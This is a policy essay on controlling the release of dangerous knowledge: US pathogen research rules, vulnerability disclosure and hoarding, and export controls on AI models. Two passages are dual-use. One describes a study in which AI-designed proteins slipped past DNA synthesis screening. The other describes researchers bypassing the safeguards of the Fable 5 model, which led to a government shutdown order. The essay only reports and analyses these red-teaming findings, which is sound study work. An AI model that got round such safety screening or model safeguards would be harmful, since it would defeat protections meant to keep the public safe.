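The Covid-19 pandemic revived debate on the subject, partly because of suspicion about American-funded studies of bat viruses in Wuhan. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but he regretted that the public would not learn more about the risky projects. COGR, an association of research universities, objected to the policy's burden on researchers and administrators.

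On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would suspend or terminate affected projects. The order allowed 120 days to write the new policy, but the White House took more than 14 months.

### What is in force in December 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the earlier policies. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research could seriously harm society and either aims at one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes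 built from mirror images of life's usual molecules. The policy separately bars funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, and for work abroad by listed people or institutions.

A new independent board must review borderline proposals and advise the funder, within 90 days if possible, on whether the ban covers them. Researchers whose work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose their grants and be ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

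Much of this system is unfinished. Agencies were supposed to set up the board by mid-October. One passage of the policy gives them until mid-November to issue guidance, while another gives them until mid-January 2027. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH has its own requirements, and there was no public sign of these by early December. In practice, the suspension that began in 2025 therefore still applies.

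The policy has little direct effect on publication. Authors must describe their precautions, and any steps they had to take to limit the spread of information, if a journal asks them to identify risky work. Editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), states that the government does not intend to impede publication. But researchers must consider the danger of the information itself when they assess a project, so officials could refuse to fund an experiment partly because of what the paper would reveal.

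Work done entirely on computers, including designing new biological agents with software, is mostly exempt unless it involves a country or institution of concern. If a researcher wants to make one of the designs in a laboratory, the ordinary rules apply. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

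The policy requires a university that takes federal money to report its risky work, even when that work is privately funded. It only encourages private laboratories that take no federal money to comply, and the White House acknowledges that it would need legislation to stop such work everywhere.

These rules are better at preventing planned experiments than at handling unexpected results. The Australian mousepox team was not looking for a way around vaccines, so a reviewer might well have approved its proposal. Under the 2026 policy, a similar American team would have to stop work and tell its funder, but it would already have its result. To keep that result out of print, officials would still have to persuade the authors and editors not to publish it, or try to classify it.

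### Too strict or too lax?

Scientists who oppose the new policy think it will stop useful research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics of the suspensions point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the halted work was on antibodies. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should instead invest in training and safer facilities.

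Officials may have been right to stop some of the suspended projects, so the number of suspensions doesn't show how much valuable work the country has lost. But a suspension of more than a year is expensive for a laboratory that has to pay staff and keep animals. The earlier pause also suggests that officials tend to stop too many projects at first, because they later released nearly half of those they had stopped.

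There is also good evidence that lighter review misses some experiments. In 2022 Boston University scientists altered the Covid virus and tested it on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. The altered strain was less lethal than the original (Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022), and the university argued that it had not needed approval. Even so, it is a bad sign that the university and its main funder disagreed about the rules after the experiment was over.

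Many researchers barely knew the rules existed. Tim Stearns, a biologist at Stanford, told the National Academies for a 2017 study that few colleagues in his department knew of the advisory board, and that a scientist could have a very successful career without ever thinking about the issue. This is one person's account, but a 2008 paper mentioned during the study had similar findings.

Journals are a weak second safeguard. Campbell said that *Nature* had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 because of possible misuse, and had rejected none of them for that reason. All six may have been safe, or editors may be reluctant to reject an interesting paper over a danger they can't measure. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on the advisory board, thought neither editors nor reviewers had the training to judge the risk. Authors can also post a paper online before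 any journal sees it.

Lipsitch told *Science* that the new policy could be anywhere between "too permissive" and "too restrictive", in remarks reprinted by the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. That seems right, because nearly any change to a microbe might alter its spread or effects, so the ban depends heavily on how the new board interprets serious harm to society. Until universities know that interpretation, a five-year loss of funding gives them a strong reason to avoid borderline projects. The government could reduce this caution by publishing worked examples of what it will and won't fund.

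### Releasing the data in tiers

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues. The paper used the kind of restricted channel the bird flu board had wanted. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous organism or toxin, and the study tested whether AI could get past these checks.

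The team used AI tools to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, including toxins, on computers without making any of them. The screening programs missed many of the designs, so the team worked with the programs' makers to improve them before publishing. The updated programs caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work like the originals. Without laboratory tests, nobody knows how many of the designs would have been toxic.

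Other scientists could not fully check these results without the designs and the code, but a poisoner could use them to learn what the software had missed. The researchers therefore published the paper openly and gave the sensitive material to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation in Geneva. They sorted it into tiers by how much harm it could do. The lowest tier contains fairly harmless summaries, the middle tiers sensitive technical data, and the highest tier software that could produce more designs.

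A researcher who wants access has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the person is a legitimate scientist with a relevant purpose. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, with a confidentiality clause. IBBIS can release a tier more widely once it is no longer dangerous, and another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft provided money to keep the system running.

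This answers most of Campbell's questions from the bird flu dispute. It is clear who holds the data, who chooses the readers and what those readers have promised. Since no American agency keeps the file, the government doesn't have to classify it to protect it from a freedom of information request. But the contract can only be used to penalise a leak after it happens, and it is hard to enforce against someone in another country. The restricted data also don't count as "published" under the export rules, so sharing the most sensitive parts across borders might still require a licence.

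Access by application would have been harder to manage for the bird flu papers. Fairly few specialists need Microsoft's designs, and most can wait for a committee to read their applications. But in 2012, health laboratories in many countries had a reason to want the mutations quickly, and some of them had helped to supply the virus.

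## How are software flaws and attack code disclosed?

A software company can fix a flaw in its program and send users the repair, called a patch, whereas nobody could send the world's population a fix for the mutations described in the 2012 bird flu papers. After users install the patch, a published description of the flaw is of little use against them. Publication can therefore help remove the danger it describes, provided that the patch reaches users before the description reaches attackers.

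A vulnerability is a software flaw that helps an intruder, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't know about, so the maker has had zero days to fix it. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker about the flaw before publishing it. Publishing is still useful after the patch is out, because users can see how urgently they need the update and outsiders can check whether the patch works.

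### The 90-day deadline

In the 1990s, researchers who thought software companies were ignoring their reports posted the flaws on public mailing lists. Companies wanted researchers to stay silent until a patch was ready, however long that took. Publishing after a fixed deadline is a compromise. In 2014 Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. The team gave every company 90 days to fix a flaw before making it public.

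On 13 October 2014, Google's team told Microsoft about a flaw that let an ordinary user of a Windows computer gain an administrator's powers. Google was due to publish the flaw on 11 January 2015. Microsoft had a fix ready for its monthly update on 13 January and asked Google to wait two more days. Google published on the 11th anyway, and Microsoft released the fix as planned. Microsoft complained that its customers might suffer because Google had held to its deadline.

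The next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready. From 2021 it also waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, to give users time to install it.

Google Project Zero (2019) defends publication deadlines partly from experience. For over a decade, its researchers had let companies choose the publication date. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. By July 2025 the team had set deadlines for 2,131 flaws and had published 95 of them without a patch. One company responded 40 per cent faster, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are the team's own figures, and an unknown researcher might not get the same attention. Some companies also moved Google's reports ahead of others that had no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying other repairs.

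The obvious objection is that publishing a flaw after a missed deadline reveals it to attackers before a patch exists. The team replied that attackers usually need to combine several flaws, and that its reports normally describe only one. Anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably have found another way in.

Evidence from real attacks supports both sides. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* quotes findings from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Attackers first used most of the year's most exploited vulnerabilities as zero-days, so the lack of publication had not protected the victims. But attackers continued to have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, before enough people had patched or replaced their systems.

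Some repairs take much longer than 90 days. Google waited 216 days before revealing Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most modern computer processors, but it extended the 90-day deadline in only ten of about 2,100 cases.

A patch can also be slow to reach users. If the flaw is in a chip's software, the chip maker sends its fix to phone makers, who have to build it into their own updates. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would try to shorten this delay by publicly naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists a flaw in Apple's macOS that it reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. That listing reveals much less than Google's announcement about quantum circuits, because everyone already assumes that macOS has undiscovered flaws.

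In November 2026 Google tightened the policy. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, wrote that the team would drop the extra 30 days and publish 90 days after each report, whether or not a patch existed. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Attackers using AI can find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027.

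Google phased in the shorter deadline because of concerns from companies it consulted. They feared that an immediate cut would expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes. They also thought that they might have to fix flaws Google reported before more severe ones, and that some companies would give up on a deadline they couldn't meet.

The new policy weakens one of the team's older arguments. If attackers can quickly turn a patch into an attack, they can presumably do the same with a published report, so a missed deadline does more harm than it used to. The case for shorter deadlines now depends mainly on how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves. That seems quite likely for a popular browser, but less so for obscure equipment in a water plant, which may also be harder to update. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure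 flaws that can't be fixed within its time limits.

The US government has also tried to help with coordination by launching Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI finds, in July 2026 (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts told Geller (2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*) that the government's promises were overblown but the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

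### Flaws that governments keep

A government that discovers a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can report it to the maker or use it to spy. Governments have become more tempted to keep these flaws secret as encryption has spread, because breaking into a phone lets an agency read messages that it can't decrypt in transit. Gaudion (2024) acknowledges in *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* that using existing flaws also avoids forcing companies to deliberately weaken their products. No American or international law expressly forbids a government from keeping a flaw secret.

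American officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which they developed in 2008 and 2009, to decide whether to disclose software flaws. They released a redacted description of the process in 2016, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation requested it. In November 2017 the White House published a fuller charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. Under the charter, agencies should disclose a new flaw unless they have a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

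An agency that finds a flaw notifies the NSA, which acts as the secretariat and tells the other members within one working day. They have five working days to say whether they agree with the agency's recommendation. If talks don't settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board votes, though an agency that loses can contest the result. The board has members from the White House budget office, the office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce and Energy, but none from companies.

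The board considers four groups of questions:

- How widely do people use the product, how much damage could an attacker do, and would users install a patch?
- How valuable is the flaw to spies, police or the military, and could they get the same results another way?
- How would companies react if they learned that the government had known about the flaw?
- How would the decision affect relations with other countries?

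The board can also take steps short of disclosure, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw, warning allies secretly, or telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw. If it votes to disclose, the agency should tell the maker within seven working days when possible, according to EPIC's *White House Vulnerability Review Charter Provides Process for Disclosing Tech Flaws* (2017).

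The charter also requires an annual public report, but the government has released few figures. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten it had reviewed in earlier years and then reconsidered. Intelligence agencies don't track how many of the 39 were patched. The appendix also doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept secret, so outsiders can't tell whether disclosure is really the default.

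Critics also object to the exceptions, under which agreements with foreign partners or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the ordinary process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that a mass shooter in San Bernardino, California, had used. The FBI said it couldn't submit the flaw for review because it hadn't bought the technical details. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, wanted the White House or Congress to require that every vulnerability go through the process. Congress tried to write the process into law but settled for reporting requirements. Gaudion doubts that more reports to Congress would help much, and proposes that the intelligence agencies' inspector general audit the stockpile instead. That seems a sensible way to check secret decisions, since the inspector general could see the flaws the government keeps.

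The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on whether someone else will find it. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* mentions a set of flaws from an outside seller that generally lasted seven years or more before anyone reported them or removed them by accident. If that is typical, rivals rarely find the same flaws quickly, so keeping one secret is less dangerous than it sounds. But Anthropic reports that different finders are now discovering the same flaw more often. In *After the Flood* (2026), Jason Healey and Michael Daniel, who was the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2014, argue that the coming surge of AI-found flaws requires changes to the process.

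### EternalBlue

A flaw that a government keeps secret can also leak. According to Gaudion, the US government found a flaw in Microsoft Windows several years before 2017 and didn't tell Microsoft, and the NSA used it to build hacking tools known as EternalBlue. The government has never officially acknowledged this, but Microsoft and others concluded that the tools came from the NSA.

Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, reportedly after the NSA learned that it had lost the tools and warned the company. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tools. In May, the WannaCry attack, which investigators later attributed to North Korea, began locking files on computers around the world and demanding payment. Hospitals in England had to turn patients away. NotPetya, which investigators attributed to Russia, followed in June. The two attacks cost governments and companies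 billions of dollars.

The patch protected people who had installed it from this exploit, so slow updating was partly to blame, though NotPetya also had other ways of spreading within a network. Still, if the NSA had told Microsoft when it found the flaw, users would have had years to update instead of two months, and there might have been no finished tool to steal. The leak was worse than an ordinary disclosure because it released working attack code, which North Korean and Russian hackers could adapt without finding the flaw themselves.

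The case is weaker evidence of how often such leaks happen. Outsiders don't know how many flaws the NSA has kept, or how many useful intelligence operations depended on them.

### Hacking tools as an export

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 states agree on which weapons and dual-use items to place under export control, and each state writes the controls into its own law. In 2013 the members added items connected with "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the computer follow outside instructions. They were targeting products such as FinFisher, spyware sold to governments.

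The control covered the technology for developing intrusion software and the tools for creating, delivering or operating it, but not the software itself. Researchers objected that this technology includes what they normally send a company when they report a flaw, such as an explanation of how to exploit it and code that proves the exploit works. Security companies said the definition also covered their own products, some of which modify other programs to protect a computer, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. An article in Just Security warned that the definition might even cover programs that install updates automatically.

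The Commerce Department proposed an American version in May 2015. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a flood of comments from companies and civil society groups, many of which feared that the rule would discourage defensive research worldwide. Export rules generally don't cover published information, so under the draft a researcher could have posted a flaw publicly without a licence, but might have needed one to take the more careful route of reporting it privately to a foreign company.

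The department withdrew the draft, and American officials asked the other Wassenaar members to change the wording. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who took part in the talks, wrote in The Hill that the group wanted to avoid disrupting the internet's defences. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. CyberScoop reported that policymakers, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the change.

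The United States finally issued its own rule in October 2021. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule exempts technology for developing intrusion software when someone exports it to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident. A researcher can therefore send an exploit to a foreign company that will fix the flaw, but may need a licence to send the same exploit to a foreign spyware maker. An exemption based on purpose works better here than one based on content, because the content might be identical in both cases.

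### Reporting to the state in China and the EU

China and the EU both require companies to report certain flaws to public authorities, but China asks for much more and also restricts publication.

| | China, since September 2021 | EU, since September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What product makers must report | Vulnerabilities in their products | Vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, and severe security incidents |
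| First deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for an early warning, then 72 hours for the main notification |
| Who receives the report | The industry ministry, which passes it to other state bodies | A national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Limits on publication | Generally none of the details before a patch, and no undisclosed flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker | None in the reporting rules |

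Three government bodies, including the police ministry, issued the Chinese regulations in July 2021. The text imposes the 48-hour duty on product makers and only encourages independent researchers to report, although Lawfare describes the duty as covering researchers. In practice, the government has applied pressure beyond what the text requires. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, software that programmers around the world had built into their products. This was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and Apache, not Alibaba, maintained the software. The industry ministry still suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

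*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) examines what happens to the reports. One of the two researchers told The World (2024) that military and intelligence institutions take part in the databases. The interview compares this to requiring American companies to report flaws to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, and then having the CIA and NSA work on its database. In *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report for Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission goes further and concludes that China's Ministry of State Security exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government.

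In one leaked conversation, employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. Microsoft reported in 2022 that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and thought the new rules were a likely reason.

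Chinese intelligence agencies can probably see some of the reported flaws and would probably want to use them, but the evidence doesn't link any particular mandatory report to a particular attack. The contest is a separate source of flaws, and the increase Microsoft saw could have had other causes. It is therefore unclear how much the rules have added to Chinese hacking, especially since the state could already find or buy zero-days. The VEP also lets spies keep flaws secret, but it covers flaws that the American government itself learns of and doesn't require companies to report the ones they find.

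China's rules may also reduce security elsewhere. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) points out that cybersecurity depends on an international community of researchers who find flaws in other people's software, and that this community includes productive researchers in China. Since the Alibaba case, engineers in China have had a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw to a foreign project.

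The EU's reporting duties come from the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies only from December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, product makers have had to report exploited flaws through a single online platform and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Organisations that support open-source software will have similar duties once their part of the law applies, to the extent that they help develop the products.

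The European reports are less useful to a spy agency than the Chinese ones because they cover only flaws that at least one attacker already knows about. But other attackers may not know about them, and a platform that collects details of unpatched flaws is an attractive target. In exceptional circumstances, the national team that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries' teams, and the European Commission set out the conditions for this in December 2025. A delay keeps the details within a smaller group but leaves those countries less able to warn people whom attackers may already be targeting.

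## What rules govern releasing an AI model, as a download or as a service?

In June 2026 the United States controlled online AI services more strictly than downloads, even though nobody can recall published weights. It cut foreigners off from two hosted models, while American companies remained free to publish model weights without a licence.

### The American threshold for weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended against restricting open weights for the time being. It wanted the government to collect evidence of the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

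The Biden administration put model weights on the export control list in January 2025, a week before it left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies based in 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Britain, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. For most other recipients, officials would refuse a licence by default.

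The bureau used the amount of computation as its measure because more computation tends to produce a more capable model, and because developers budget for it before training starts. It accepted that better measures might appear, and noted that some companies had learned to get more capability from the same amount of computation. A fixed threshold therefore gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

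Published weights were exempt, following the general rule that published technology is outside export control, but the bureau also gave other reasons for the exemption. As far as it knew, nobody had published a model above the threshold, and the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had built leading translation tools with them. The bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now".

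A company could therefore have posted its weights publicly without a licence, but would have needed one to send the same file privately to a customer in India. Closed models less capable than the best open one also needed no licence, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

The rule put no new restrictions on using models over the internet, even the most advanced ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security said online access would let people abroad benefit while the weights stayed somewhere secure.

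### Did the government rescind the rule?

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department issued a press release about the rule, and lawyers have described the release's effect differently. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on returning to office. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* dates the rescission to May 2025.

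Both accounts appear to be wrong. The law firm Pillsbury says the press release announced a plan to rescind and replace the rule, and that companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release itself counted as a rule.

The strongest evidence that the bureau had not rescinded its 2025 framework comes from 2026. The bureau had earlier said that it intended to rescind portions of the framework, and on 26 February it sent the White House budget office a final rule for review. It would not have needed to do so if it had already rescinded the framework. It withdrew the rule in March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). At the end of June, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*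 (Reddie, 2026) still described the licensing requirement for weights as "currently not enforced".

The control on weights therefore seems to remain in the regulations, though exporters have probably never had to comply with it. A later administration might be able to revive it faster than it could write a new one.

### Support for open weights and a private review

The Trump administration encouraged open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said they were valuable to start-ups and researchers, and that American ones could become global standards. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models.

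In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking, and the White House began considering some kind of control. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing AI models much as the government approves new medicines. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the technology industry and other White House officials resisted.

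The executive order of 2 June was much milder and only asked developers to share certain new models early. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes section 3(c) as the most important clause, because it says that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to an article in Just Security, the president could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute.

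On 4 August the White House showed the leading AI companies a framework for these reviews. It has not published the text, so public accounts rely on leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) report that open-weight models are exempt. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says the framework covers only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities, and that companies might interpret that phrase differently from the White House.

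Testing before release matters most for open models, because nobody can withdraw them afterward, so the exemption is odd if the purpose is to catch dangerous models in time. It makes more sense if officials believe, as the bureau did in 2025, that open American models are weaker than the best closed ones. The people who described the framework to reporters said open models might have to be reviewed later if their abilities improved sharply.

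Keeping the framework private also means that a small developer would find it hard to tell when its next model might lose an exemption, because it has never seen the terms. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants it to publish the text. The White House had not published it by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

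### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Andy Jassey, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the administration.

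The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred access by any foreign national, in any country, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

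Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. Every model the company tried could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If the tests are right, the government shut down a hosted service partly over help that people could get from a model it did not control. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has not published any evidence against it. Officials may have worried less about this technique than about a later one that bypassed Fable's safeguards completely, which would have given the public something close to Mythos.

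The department used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without public notice or comment. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

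Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cited two powers:

- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

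The military intelligence provision is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual reason for concern about foreign intelligence services. But that concern does not explain why a Canadian lawyer or a Japanese student should need a licence. The interim power, unlike that provision, is not limited to particular countries, but it still applies to exports, so the department had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

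In a letter on 26 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, partly lifted the restriction on Mythos. Organisations on an approved list could use it again, as could foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The restriction on Fable stayed in place. On 30 June the government removed the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable.

Anthropic made concessions at the same time, perhaps in return. It trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fortune reported that the company also promised to let federal authorities test new models before release. Anthropic called for binding rules that would apply equally to every leading developer.

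No court had ruled on the order by then. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, had asked a federal court in Washington to cancel it, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the judge may never decide the question. The encryption lawsuits of the 1990s ended similarly.

The order affected other companies too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested the limit. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a general release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that reviews are voluntary in name only once a government has shown what it can do to a company that refuses. The centre often criticises the administration, but its description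 seems fair for the few companies with the most capable hosted models. In one way they are worse off than ordinary licence applicants, who can usually read the criteria and appeal.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends a question to an Anthropic model running in Virginia, the weights stay in Virginia. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control: the weights, the answers or access to the model.

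The weights are the easiest to fit into the law. They are a technical file, and giving them to a foreigner inside the United States could be a deemed export, like showing controlled process data to a foreign student. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign engineers at AI companies. Rozenshtein points out that some of those engineers might be needed to repair the safeguards.

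Rozenshtein thinks the government's case is more plausible if it concerns the model's answers. The export list already covers some hacking tools and information needed to develop or use them. A model that explains to a foreign user how to build such a tool may therefore have sent controlled technology abroad, as an engineer would by emailing the same explanation. On this theory, an export can occur even if the user never sees the weights.

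This argument would support a control on dangerous answers, but most of what people ask a model has nothing to do with controlled items. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the two models as needing a licence, without saying which controlled items their answers would help someone make.

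The remaining theory is that giving access to a model releases the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that officials would support this theory by citing distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this. If distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling unlimited answers resembles gradually handing over the model.

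But the department's own rules and past decisions mostly point the other way:

- In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on its website in June 2026.
- When it revised its definitions in 2016, the bureau explained that "potential access" to technology does not count as releasing it.
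- The deemed export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled person can recover some of the source code from the object code. Distillation is also a laborious way of recovering something the seller did not hand over.
- The 2025 rule on weights distinguished exporting a model from letting foreigners use it online, and put no new limits on online use.

In January 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had this power. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

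The Harvard essay suggests that Fable might qualify as published software. This is one of the critics' weaker arguments, because anyone could query the model but nobody outside the company and its partners could obtain it. The word "models" in the EAR's definition of technology does little to support the government's position, since it was there by 1996, well before models like Fable existed.

The Treasury already uses its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so these powers may seem a better fit. To apply them to a model, the government would have to explain why the model's answers are not "informational materials", which the law behind those powers protects.

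The order probably went beyond existing law for ordinary users. Its legal basis was stronger for foreign employees who handled the weights, and perhaps for answers that gave real help with a controlled hacking tool. Officials who want a control that would survive in court could publish a technical description of the models that worry them. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category in the export list for new items of this kind. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered, though the government would still need a convincing reason to treat online use as an export.

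### China's draft list and registration duty

Chinese companies publish the weights of some of their best models, and until October 2026 it was uncertain how long their government would allow this. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that President Xi Jinping had praised openness in a July speech but also called for security and control. Open releases had won Chinese developers attention and users around the world. Webster doubted that officials were very worried about dissidents, because the state watches its domestic internet closely, but thought the danger of cyberattacks on China might eventually turn them against open releases.

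China's commerce and science ministries issued *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, on 16 October. It proposed additions to the list of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. It also created a separate, temporary duty to register exports, and that duty took effect the same day.

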